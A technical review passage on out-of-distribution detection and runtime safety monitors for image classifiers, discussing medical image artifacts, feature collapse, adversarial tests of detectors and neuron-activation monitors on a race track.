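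Lucky guesses alone do not improve a careless detector's score, because a detector that accepts the 500 lucky guesses must also accept the 500 unlucky ones. Chow's rule would reject them all if errors were penalized heavily enough. But a network can be right repeatedly for a bad reason, and then error labels mark all those answers as safe. Two studies of vision systems for landing aircraft define scope in ways that could help. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines scope as the inputs on which the network is "acceptably accurate", which suggests judging a kind of input by its error rate instead of by one answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) counts an input as in scope only if the network's internal representation contains the features its output is known to rely on. If those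 features are missing, the monitor should discard the answer, even if it is right.

Confidence scores also have a built-in advantage, since MSP and the error label both come from the same class probabilities. Averly and Chao accept this as natural, because training a network to avoid misclassification also shapes its MSP. This advantage is a legitimate reason to use MSP for catching errors, but it lasts only while confidence tracks accuracy. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that its creators selected because a network misclassified them with high confidence. The ordinary ResNet-50 got none of them right, so every alarm would have been correct, but MSP flagged only 18.5%. CLIP got 22.8% right and MSP flagged 10.5%, so CLIP misclassified at least two-thirds of the photographs without MSP flagging them.

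## Medical image experiments and the case for alarms when the output is unchanged

Scoring a detector by the network's errors assumes that a right answer needs no alarm. But a medical network can be right because of a mark in the image that has nothing to do with the disease. It can also keep its answer because its features do not capture an important change. In either case, a doctor might want an alarm even though the output looks fine.

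### Right answers that depend on a ruler

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, looked for cases where a network got the right answer by accident on skin photographs and breast ultrasound images. They trained networks on images without rulers or written annotations, then tested them on 250 skin photographs with a ruler and 228 ultrasound images with annotations. They also covered the ruler or annotations in a copy of each test image, using pixels from elsewhere in the image, and compared the network's answers on the two versions.

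Some of the network's answers were correct only when the ruler was in the image. A ruler carries no information about the disease, so these answers were correct by coincidence. A detector scored on how well it catches the network's errors still gets credit for accepting them.

A mark can also raise the network's confidence. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest this happens when the mark resembles a pattern that went with one diagnosis in the training data. When they discarded the predictions with the lowest MSP, accuracy on the rest rose, but so did the share of the remaining marked images that the network classified correctly only because of the mark. The table gives their AUROC figures for a ResNet-18.

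| Images and detector | Finding marked images | Finding wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, MSP | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| Skin, Mahalanobis | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Breast, MSP | 55.8% | 66.3% |
| Breast, Mahalanobis | 77.1% | 52.7% |

MSP barely separated marked images from unmarked ones, as did the Mahalanobis distance with right and wrong predictions on the breast images. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend using both and rejecting an image if either score is too low. With this method, the remaining predictions were more accurate and fewer of them depended on a mark, but it also rejected more images.

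These coincidences count against the correct-answer standard but not the unchanged-output standard, because the ruler changed the network's output from wrong to right. Checking for such a change requires a copy of the image without the ruler, which a hospital does not have when a new photograph arrives.

### What a classifier does not learn to distinguish

An output can also stay the same because the network discards the information that changed. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, give an example with two features, each with a mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 in the training data. Apart from a little noise, the label depends only on the sign of the first feature, so the best classifier ignores the second. It classifies the input (1, 1000) as positive, even though the second value is a thousand standard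 deviations from the mean.

If the features are medical measurements, van Amersfoort and colleagues would want an alarm, because an abnormal value is notable in itself. If the second feature is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it. The training data could be identical in the two cases, so someone who knows what the features mean has to decide whether an alarm is needed.

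The detector may be unable to raise the alarm, because training can remove the second feature from the hidden layers. An abnormal input then has the same hidden features as an ordinary one, which Van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse. It is the opposite of over-sensitivity, in which hidden features keep differences that do not affect the output.

Li and colleagues produced a simple case of feature collapse by training a ResNet-18 to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks and then testing it on dogs. Because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, their features overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Confidence-based detectors can't fix this, since the network computes its logits from the same features.

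The problem is less severe in larger networks. To estimate the best possible performance of a feature-based detector, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and new images. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier scored more than 5 AUROC points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD. They call this gap irreducible, but that is a little too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

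Medical networks may be especially prone to feature collapse because many of them learn from one kind of image. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that training on a single domain suppresses the feature directions that would reveal a change of domain, making both distances and logits less sensitive to it. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) reports that a ResNet fine-tuned on one domain missed 38.9% of images from other domains, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. A nearest-neighbor detector on a pretrained network missed only 0.9% of them. But it also missed 79.7% of images of new classes from the familiar domain, so the more general features made new domains easier to detect but new classes harder.

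### Preserving differences in the input

Some researchers try to prevent feature collapse by making the network keep differences that classification does not need. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) call a network distance-aware if its uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training data. They argue that good uncertainty estimates require this property.

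Their argument assumes the worst about unfamiliar inputs. The network has learned nothing about the labels outside the region covered by its training data, so the true label there could be whichever one makes its prediction most costly. The safest prediction for an input x is then

p(y | x) = P(familiar) × p_network(y | x) + P(unfamiliar) × 1/K

where K is the number of classes. Suppose a network with two classes gives "benign" a probability of 98%, and the input has a 40% chance of being familiar. The safest probability for "benign" is 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.5, or about 69%. A new scanner that makes the image look less familiar would lower this figure even if the network's own answer stayed at 98%.

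Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is conservative. For a network that predicts the course of a cancer, it means that every unfamiliar case might be a different cancer needing a completely different treatment. They note that a less extreme prediction makes sense when new inputs are related to known classes, as pickup trucks are to trucks. Covariate shift is milder still, since the correct labels do not change. The argument is therefore much weaker for an operator who knows that only the lighting has changed than for one who knows nothing about the change.

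*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced their method, SNGP, which replaces a network's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training features. SNGP also limits how much the hidden layers can stretch distances. To keep the layers from shrinking distances too much, it relies on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still ranks SNGP among the strongest single-network methods.

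For the features h(x) of any two inputs x and x′, the aim is

a × distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ b × distance(x, x′)

with a greater than zero. If a is 0.5, any input change of size 10 must move the features by at least 5. This holds for a tumor and for a dimmer lamp alike. Liu and colleagues say that distance should reflect meaningful differences, so that two sentences with the same meaning count as close even if they share few words. But the limit on stretching works with ordinary numerical distance, by which a dimmer lamp can be a large change. A network that satisfies the inequality therefore avoids feature collapse partly by keeping the differences that can set off needless alarms.

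Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, tested such a constraint with CIFAR-10 as training data and house numbers as OOD data. With the constraint, one method's AUROC rose from 49.8% to 95.9% and another's from 87.6% to 95.8%. The comparison overstates the effect of the constraint alone, because the constrained networks also had a different and more accurate design. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection against feature collapse to the residual connections. It also reports that a network whose design forced it to encode color did worse on colored digits after training on ordinary ones.

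### Marks on X-rays, skin and metal

Anthony, Kamnitsas and two colleagues later tested how well detectors find visible marks that carry no information about the diagnosis. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* reports that detectors find a mark more easily when it resembles the part of the image that the network relies on. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. Later experiments found a similar effect in people, who notice unexpected objects more often when these resemble what they are watching.

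The researchers' most controlled experiment used chest X-rays. They trained networks to recognize an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright region, and then added a square covering 1% of each test image at a random position. The Mahalanobis detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones, with an average difference of 6.3 AUROC points between the brightest and darkest. When the researchers darkened the heart in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to find, by 4.3 points. Since the squares were the same in both tests, the reversal must have come from what the networks had learned.

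For a larger test, the researchers labeled 11,355 images by the color of the marks in them. Most were skin photographs with ink or with the colored charts that photographers place beside a lesion. A smaller set showed metal nuts and pills marked with ink. The researchers trained the skin photograph networks to separate malignant from benign lesions, using only images without ink, charts or rulers. They called a mark similar if its average color was close to that of the lesions, so red ink was similar and green, purple and black ink were dissimilar. They tested 40 detectors in 3,795 configurations, on three network designs with 25 training runs each.

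On skin photographs with a ResNet-18, average AUROC was lower for dissimilar marks than for similar ones, by 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for confidence-based detectors.

| Kind of mark | Average drop, feature-based | Average drop, confidence-based |
|---|---|---|
| Ink | 12.1 points | 1.0 points |
| Color charts | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Both | 7.1 points | 1.5 points |

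The two families thus differ only on the ink test, which is weak because just 22 photographs had red ink alone, compared with 1,481 that had purple alone. The published confidence intervals cover variation between training runs but not the chance that these 22 photographs were unusual, which could shift the AUROC by several points. The chart test used more than 900 photographs in each group, so its small drop of about two points is better established.

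The researchers also recolored the charts, which rules out differences between the photographs. When they turned red, orange and yellow charts black, the AUROC fell from 96.7% to 93.8% for the Mahalanobis distance and from 91.3% to 85.9% for the nearest-neighbor method. Recoloring the other charts to match the average color of the lesions had mixed results, raising the Mahalanobis AUROC from 95.4% to 96.1% but lowering the nearest-neighbor AUROC from 90.6% to 89.0%.

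The industrial results add little because there were only eight photographs of metal nuts for each ink color, and the two colors, blue and black, were almost equally far from the color of the metal. The supplement is also inconsistent about which color counts as similar.

All these figures are also best cases, because the researchers chose the best configuration separately for each kind of mark. In some layers of the ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis distance detected red ink no better than purple or black. An engineer choosing one layer in advance could get lower scores and might not see the effect at all.

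### High-variance directions and the projection remedy

According to the researchers, the color of a mark mostly moves the features along high-variance directions, to which the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight, so even a striking color adds little to the distance.

To test this, they split the feature space into perpendicular directions and measured how well each one separated similar marks from dissimilar ones. Directions with more variance tended to separate them better (rank correlation 0.47). This supports the explanation but leaves much of the effect unaccounted for. The nearest-neighbor method does not normally divide by the variance, yet its average drop was 8.2 points, slightly more than the 7.3 points for the Mahalanobis distance.

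Their remedy removes the five directions that best separate the two groups of marks, which they call the nuisance subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are these directions, each feature vector z becomes

z′ = z − U Uᵀ z

and the detector then works with z′. The researchers found the directions using color charts and tested the remedy on ink.

| Detector | Red ink, before | Red ink, after | Other ink, before | Other ink, after |
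|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 77.5% | 63.6% | 75.8% |
| Feature norm | 75.1% | 75.3% | 52.9% | 74.5% |
| XOOD-M | 80.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% | 61.0% |

The projection almost closed the gap for the first two detectors but made XOOD-M worse on both kinds of ink. Its performance also depends on removing the right number of directions. With ten removed instead of five, the Mahalanobis detector fell to 53.7% on red ink and 59.4% on the other colors. An engineer needs labeled photographs of marks to find the directions, although the result on ink suggests that the photographs can show a different kind of mark.

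Discounting alone does not easily explain why the remedy works, because removing a direction discounts it even further, to a weight of zero. The color directions may hide a signal that lies in other directions. Suppose an unmarked photograph lies 2 standard deviations from the mean along a color direction and 1 along another direction, for a squared distance of 4 + 1 = 5. If dark ink moves it to 0 along the first and 1.8 along the second, the squared distance falls to 3.24 and the marked photograph looks more familiar. Without the color direction, the squared distance rises from 1 to 3.24, so the detector has a better chance of detecting the ink.

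The researchers also applied random color changes during training to teach the network to tolerate them. Mild changes reduced accuracy on clean images by only 0.1 points, while stronger ones reduced accuracy by 5.5 points. With mild changes, Mahalanobis detection improved by 8.6 points for red ink and 7.3 for other ink, so the gap between them remained. MSP detection of red ink fell by 6.3 points. Training a network to tolerate color changes therefore does not necessarily make every detector less sensitive to them.

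### Seemingly irrelevant ink and the network's accuracy

In the Invisible Gorilla experiments, the networks' accuracy was about 20 points lower on photographs with purple ink on the skin than on clean ones, and about 9 points lower with black ink. Engineers therefore need to measure whether a mark affects the network before tuning a detector to ignore it. Without that measurement, an engineer might well have listed ink as a harmless change because it is not part of a lesion.

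How easily the Mahalanobis detector caught an ink color was only weakly related to how much that color reduced accuracy, with a correlation of 0.39 between AUROC and accuracy loss across colors. Even at a threshold strict enough to reject a fifth of all clean photographs, the detector accepted about 64% of photographs with green, purple or black ink.

The drops in accuracy may not be entirely due to the ink, because the inked and clean photographs show different lesions. If doctors tend to mark the lesions that worry them, the inked photographs could be harder to classify even without the ink. Removing the ink from those photographs, as Anthony and Kamnitsas did with rulers, would separate the effect of the ink from that of the lesions.

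Even if purple ink caused the whole drop, it might leave the network's answer unchanged on up to four-fifths of the photographs that contain it. An alarm on any of those would be false by the unchanged-output standard. But photographs with ink would be much riskier as a group than clean ones, and nobody can tell at the time of the alarm which answers the ink has changed.

### Which changes deserve an alarm

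The table compares a policy of flagging only wrong answers with one of flagging any image in which something unfamiliar could affect the diagnosis.

| Skin photograph | Flag only wrong answers | Flag unfamiliar evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purple ink, same correct answer with and without it | Accept | Flag |
| Ruler, answer correct only because of it | Accept | Flag |
| Glare hides the lesion, network guesses correctly | Accept | Flag |
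| Clean, familiar photograph, wrong answer | Flag | Accept |
| Slight blur that does not affect accuracy | Accept, if the answer is right | Accept, once someone has measured this |

The Invisible Gorilla paper supports the second policy in high-risk settings. It describes covariate shifts as a continuum from benign corruptions to artifacts that hide, distort or remove the visual cues a diagnosis needs, with no generally accepted line between the two. It argues that a detector should reject images at the harmful end even when the network happens to classify them correctly, because those predictions are not trustworthy, but it does not call for an alarm on every blurred image. However, its AUROC figures treat all marked photographs as targets, including those the network classified correctly, so a high figure does not show that a detector singles out the harmful marks.

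Li and colleagues would prefer that networks more often handle the change correctly instead of raising an alarm. They argue that many users want correct answers more than a warning when images are noisy or come from another hospital. Engineers also design networks to keep the output the same under such changes, so the output is a poor way to detect them. Making a network more cautious can also reduce its accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained one to be uncertain about a set of unrelated images, its accuracy on altered images of known objects fell by more than 10%.

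An alarm in a clinic mainly takes up a doctor's time. Suppose a network is right on 85% of clean photographs and 65% of those with purple ink, and a doctor who reviews a photograph corrects any error. A doctor who reviews 100 photographs with purple ink then corrects 35 errors, or one for every 2.9 reviews. In 100 photographs with a harmless change, the doctor corrects only 15, or one for every 6.7 reviews, which is no better than reviewing clean photographs at random.

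If leaving an error uncorrected is only twice as bad as having a doctor review a photograph, even the purple ink does not justify an alarm. If it is five times as bad, the clinic should flag the ink and ignore the harmless change. If it is ten times as bad, as a missed melanoma easily might be, a doctor should review every photograph, and the detector is useful only for deciding which to look at first.

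Unnecessary alarms also take attention from other work. *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* (2026) measured this for software that highlights suspected lesions on a doctor's screen. In live use, 65% of 817 false prompts drew the doctor's gaze, typically for about 1.1 seconds, although the prompts lasted only about 0.27 seconds. An OOD alarm that withholds a diagnosis would probably take longer to deal with, because someone then has to make the diagnosis.

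This calculation needs an error rate for each kind of change, which engineers can measure only for changes they foresee. For example, they can photograph lesions with and without purple ink, or cover a ruler in an image and run the network again. They have no error rate for an unexpected mark, so the worst-case reasoning of Liu and colleagues is a sensible default until someone has checked enough flagged images to measure one.

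## Tests with very small perturbations, and a monitor built to tolerate them

Ink, rulers and blur are changes that people have noticed in real images. Theory implies many others that nobody has seen, because an image can change in a huge number of directions without affecting the network's logits. A worst-case test uses the gradient of the detector's score to search for the small pixel change that moves the score most. The test isolates over-sensitivity only if it also requires the network's output to stay the same, and most published tests do not require this.

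These tests usually limit how far each color value may move. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so a limit of 1/255 allows a change of one level, which is practically invisible. Small changes to many values add up if they all move the detector's score in the same direction. Suppose the score depends equally strongly on each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. The worst change then moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random change of the same size, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of values. A detector can therefore fail a worst-case test and still barely react to ordinary sensor noise.

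### Moving images across the detector's threshold

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested detectors on a large vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data. A higher Mahalanobis score means an image is more likely to be flagged as out-of-distribution. A tiny change to a CIFAR-100 photograph of a crab raised its score from about 1,000, typical of in-distribution images, to about 2,800, typical of CIFAR-10 images. A tiny change to a CIFAR-10 airplane lowered its score from about 2,800 to 600. If detectors are judged by whether they identify which dataset an image came from, the first change would cause a false alarm and the second a missed detection.

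The second effect is the only one Fort measured on more than single examples. He altered 128 OOD images by at most 1/255 to make them look familiar and compared them with unaltered CIFAR-100 images.

| Detector | OOD images | AUROC before | AUROC after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 27.5% | 66.8 |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 41.3% | 56.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 71.8% | 25.3 |
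| Mahalanobis | House numbers | 99.4% | 34.5% | 64.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | House numbers | 97.2% | 43.2% | 54.0 |

A detector based on CLIP did worst, falling from 94.7% to below 10% on CIFAR-10.

The relative Mahalanobis distance is the squared distance to each class minus the squared distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all the training data. In the earlier example with two features and class means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), moving an input by 0.5 along feature 2 adds 25 to both squared distances, so the relative distance stays the same. The subtraction cancels the effect of movement in directions that do not separate the class means. This may explain the smaller loss on CIFAR-10, but the relative distance still lost 54 points on the house numbers.

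Image size also had a large effect. Fort enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 by 32 pixels to 384 by 384 for the network, which gave 144 times as many values to adjust. When he altered the small image before enlarging it, the Mahalanobis AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell only to 93.1%, so most of the loss in the table came from adjusting pixels that the original image did not have.

Fort neither held the network's answer fixed nor reported it. The network may have changed its label for the crab image when the detector's score changed, so his experiments show that the detectors are fragile but do not separate over-sensitivity from responses to a changed answer.

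### Opposite verdicts on the same altered image

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, compared 16 detectors on images altered to make the network give a wrong answer. They limited two of their four kinds of attack to changes of at most 4/255 on ImageNet-1K and 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets. The stronger of these two attacks succeeded on 99.97% of images with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. They counted every altered image as one the detector should flag.

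With that network and attack, the AUROC was 0.1% for Energy, 4.1% for MSP, 55.7% for the nearest-neighbor method and 99.95% for the Mahalanobis distance. A figure near zero means that the detector rated altered images as more familiar than almost all clean ones, probably because the attack made the network very confident in its wrong answer. Against a simpler attack, the Mahalanobis distance fell to 52.9% and Energy rose to 74.4%.

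These attacks almost always changed the network's answer, so the comparison measures missed alarms. It could favor over-sensitive detectors, since one that flagged every tiny pixel change would get a perfect score.

Li, Chang and Chen (2025) take the opposite view in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. They argue that an altered photograph of a known object is still in-distribution and that flagging it causes needless alarms. They tested detectors with known and new images under attack, using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and changes of up to 8/255. Under one strong attack, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 96.8% to 73.6%. The AUROC of their own method, which trains the network on altered images, fell only from 95.8% to 94.7%.

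Their attacks also aim to change the network's answer, which they did not hold fixed, so some of the alarms they count as needless could be on inputs the network gets wrong. The two studies therefore count opposite behavior as correct on the same photograph, and neither tests what a detector does when the answer stays the same.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) distinguishes attacks that make known images look new from attacks that make new images look known. The first kind causes false alarms, if images are classed as known or new by their data source. The paper proposes a remedy called ROSS. The table gives AUROC for changes of up to 4/255, averaged over several OOD datasets.

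| Detector | CIFAR-10, known made to look new | CIFAR-10, new made to look known | CIFAR-100, known made to look new | CIFAR-100, new made to look known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.7% | 25.1% | 32.4% | 21.8% |
| Energy | 51.2% | 22.9% | 20.5% | 22.7% |
| MSP with ROSS | 69.7% | 70.0% | 52.7% | 52.8% |
| Energy with ROSS | 71.5% | 70.0% | 56.4% | 57.6% |

Making known images look new is thus enough to reduce MSP and Energy to chance on CIFAR-10 and below chance on CIFAR-100. MSP's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.4% to 27.9% when the limit on the change rose from 2/255 to 8/255.

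ROSS makes 25 noisy copies of the input, scores each one and takes the median, m. The random noise disrupts a finely tuned change. ROSS also rewards inputs whose scores vary little from copy to copy:

score = min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) × (1 + 0.05/σ)

Here t is the value below which 5% of familiar images' medians fall, and σ is the typical distance of the copies' scores from the median. If t is 0.6 and m is 0.9, the score is 2.4 when σ is 0.01 and 1.05 when σ is 0.1. The reward applies only above t, so if the operator also uses t as the alarm threshold, the reward cannot prevent an alarm, and the median alone determines whether one is raised.

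The comparison somewhat favors ROSS, because the attacks targeted the original score, not the smoothed one. Stoica and colleagues also let the network's answer change. MSP cannot fall unless the class probabilities change, and a search that keeps lowering it may make a different class the most probable.

### Keeping the label fixed

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) lowered a network's confidence in its correct answers and raised its confidence in its wrong ones, without changing any predicted label. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet stayed at 76.01%, but MSP became much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The table gives AURC, where lower is better.

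| Largest change to a color value | ResNet-50, AURC | EfficientNet-B0, AURC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| About 0.13/255 | 14.2% | 7.9% |
| About 1.3/255 | 43.7% | 18.5% |
| About 13/255 | 45.7% | 30.1% |

For these results, Galil and El-Yaniv computed the changes on ten other ResNet-50 networks and used only the labels from the network under attack. Computing them on ResNet-50 networks probably explains why the attack affected the ResNet-50 more than the EfficientNet-B0. The smallest change is about an eighth of one brightness level, so rounding the pixels to whole levels would erase it.

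This experiment shows that MSP can be over-sensitive if "unchanged output" means an unchanged label, but the logits did change. AURC does not count needless alarms, because it combines the effects of lower confidence in right answers and higher confidence in wrong ones.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls an attack that only lowers confidence an "underconfidence attack" and classifies it as a threat to availability, because people would start ignoring sound answers. According to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), the 2023 paper covered this attack only in theory and implemented the opposite one. The attack most relevant to needless alarms has therefore been tested less.

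### Monitors that remember neuron patterns

Some detectors record which combinations of hidden neurons are active on the training data and warn when an input produces a new one. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, run the training images through the trained network and note which neurons in a layer near the output are on (above zero) or off. For each class, they store the patterns of the images that the network classified correctly. The monitor then checks whether each new input's pattern is stored for its predicted class, and warns if it isn't.

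A monitor that requires an exact match warns if the stored pattern is 1011 and a slight change in the image switches off the last neuron, giving 1010. Cheng and colleagues therefore also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons.

The tests used MNIST handwritten digits and a stop-sign monitor for a traffic-sign network. The table converts the reported percentages into counts, assuming the standard 10,000 MNIST test images and 240 traffic-sign images, a number that fits all the traffic-sign percentages.

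| Test images | Neurons that may differ | Warnings on errors | Warnings on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 82 | 684 |
| MNIST | 1 | 44 | 157 |
| MNIST | 2 | 19 | 41 |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 8 | 71 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 7 | 29 |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Without tolerance, the stop-sign monitor gave warnings for a third of ordinary test images. Allowing three neurons to differ removed nearly all the needless warnings and lost only two of the eight useful ones, though these counts are very small. On MNIST, tolerance removed 94% of the needless warnings but also 77% of the useful ones.

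Cheng and colleagues also reduced the number of neurons to monitor, partly because their storage method becomes impractical beyond about 200. They kept the neurons with the largest gradients, those whose activation most strongly affects the logit of the class. In the last hidden layer, this gradient is the weight that connects the neuron to the class. Raising a neuron's activation from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the logit if its weight is 2, but only 0.01 if its weight is 0.01. Ignoring the neuron with the smaller weight prevents alarms about a change that hardly affects the answer. Kozyra and Reinert apply a related idea to the detector score.

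Selecting neurons this way does not remove all the over-sensitivity. The activation of an important neuron can rise from 0 to 0.001, which adds only 0.002 to the logit but still flips the neuron from off to on. The stop-sign monitor tracked only 21 of 84 neurons and still issued warnings for a third of the images.

Box monitors such as Outside-the-Box store the range of each neuron's values instead of on-off patterns. In *Hack The Box*, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar (2021) tested whether a change could push an accepted input outside its box without changing the network's label. Their best search method found such changes for handwritten digits while preserving the digit's shape. This tests same-label over-sensitivity more directly than the experiments by Fort or by Stoica and colleagues. However, the networks were small, and only about 20 inputs were tested on each. The search also looked for the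 nearest rejected image without limiting the size of the change, so the experiment shows that such changes exist but not that invisible changes are enough.

### False alarms on a race track

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, encountered false alarms without any attacker. He used a monitor on a laboratory race track, where a network turned camera images into waypoints for a vehicle to follow. Tiny changes in lighting during the day caused false alarms. Cheng considers a false-alarm rate of about 1% too high for autonomous driving. At 30 images a second, that rate would mean 18 false alarms a minute.

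Cheng's remedy is to store every value that a neuron could take if the training image had been slightly different. He chooses a layer of the network, which can be the input, and lets each value there shift by up to Δ. He then calculates the lowest and highest values that each monitored neuron could reach.

For example, suppose a monitored neuron computes v = 3a − 2b from two earlier values. A training image gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, so v = 0.3. With Δ = 0.1, v can be as low as 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.2 and as high as 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.8. The monitor therefore stores the interval from −0.2 to 0.8 instead of the single value 0.3.

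Suppose a change in daylight moves a to 0.42 and b to 0.68, so v = −0.1. If the lowest value of v in training was 0.3, an ordinary box monitor raises an alarm. The new monitor does not, because its range extends down to at least −0.2.

The on-off version works similarly. The training value of 0.3 counts as "on" and the new value of −0.1 as "off", so an ordinary monitor may not have stored the resulting pattern. The new monitor's interval includes values on both sides of zero, so the monitor stores "don't care" for this neuron and accepts either state. A pattern with several "don't care" entries covers many combinations, as when 1, don't care, don't care, 0 covers 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110.

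Cheng also describes a finer version that divides each neuron's values into four ranges. With dividing lines at −1, 0 and 1, the interval from −0.2 to 0.8 overlaps only the two middle ranges. This monitor accepts −0.1 but can warn about 5, which a "don't care" entry would accept.

The method guarantees that the monitor will not raise an alarm if every value of a new input at the chosen layer is within Δ of the corresponding value for one training example. This is because the stored intervals include every value that such an input can produce. The guarantee does not cover a change in lighting that exceeds Δ, even if the change is harmless. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes related guarantees on how far an attack can move a network's confidence.

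### Results on the track

In Cheng's best case, the ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images from normal conditions. The new monitor cut this by 80%, to 0.125%, and detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as well as the ordinary one. At 30 images a second, false alarms would fall from about 11 to about 2 a minute.

With the same neurons and settings, the new monitor accepts everything the ordinary one accepts, so it cannot raise more false alarms. Cheng's finding that detection hardly suffered is more informative, but he gives no figures for it. He also does not give the number of test images. Five false alarms in 800 images with the ordinary monitor and one in 800 with the new one would produce almost exactly his percentages, although a larger test could produce them too. He calls the evaluation preliminary.

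Cheng counts an alarm as false if the vehicle was in the conditions engineers built the system for. He did not require the waypoints to stay the same or report whether they did. The trial therefore shows fewer false alarms by his definition, but only suggests that the monitor is less over-sensitive.

### What tolerance lets through

The guarantee applies whether or not a small change affects the network's answer. In the worked example, suppose the vehicle steers left if v is above zero and right otherwise. The change from 0.3 to −0.1 reverses the steering, but the guarantee rules out an alarm. An engineer could reduce the risk of missing such a change by also calculating the possible range of the output, and widening the stored values only for training images whose output stays nearly the same.

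Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar found a similar problem with box monitors. In a test with 100 handwritten digits, most of the alterations that changed the network's answer also passed the monitor. Enlarging the boxes let more through, and using two or three smaller boxes per class caught more.

The calculated intervals can also be wider than necessary. Suppose two neurons each copy a value x between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero. Cheng's implementation tracks each neuron's range separately, so it subtracts one range from the other and gets an interval from −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width can grow from layer to layer. It does not break the guarantee, but it makes the monitor accept values that no change within Δ could produce. Cheng mentions other ways to calculate the ranges, including zonotopes, which keep track of shared inputs like x.

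If the intervals are wide enough, almost every neuron is marked "don't care" and the monitor accepts nearly anything. Cheng found that some monitors had no false alarms but also gave few warnings, so they were of little use. A low false-alarm rate is therefore meaningful only when considered together with the detection rate.

Even a strict monitor can miss very strange images. *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) adds limited noise to a chest X-ray until its features in a ResNet-18 almost match those of an ordinary ImageNet photograph. The average difference between the features was usually less than 0.1% of the largest feature value. As with feature collapse, a monitor that uses only those features can hardly distinguish the two images, and wider intervals make such a match easier to achieve.

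### Later monitors

Other trials have also found that false alarms are common with monitors of this kind. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) reports many false alarms for Outside-the-Box on attacked images. It also finds that some monitors detect new classes barely better than chance.

Newer designs are meant to be more selective, rather than just accepting wider ranges. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a monitor that checks only neurons whose values always have the same sign for a given class. It warns only if enough of them leave their normal range, so one neuron slightly outside its range need not cause an alarm. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes a method that groups similar training examples and gives each group its own box, so that it does not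 accept the empty space between groups.

The best layer to monitor also depends on the task. *TRIM* (2026) monitors networks that use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to locate objects in three dimensions. It cites evidence that the early layers of such networks are more informative than the final features. It also notes that a missed object may leave no candidate detection, and so no confidence score to check. If the network misses a pedestrian both before and after a change in the light, its output is unchanged, but a driver would still want the monitor to raise an alarm.

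## Experiments with detectors that weigh a change by the network's sensitivity

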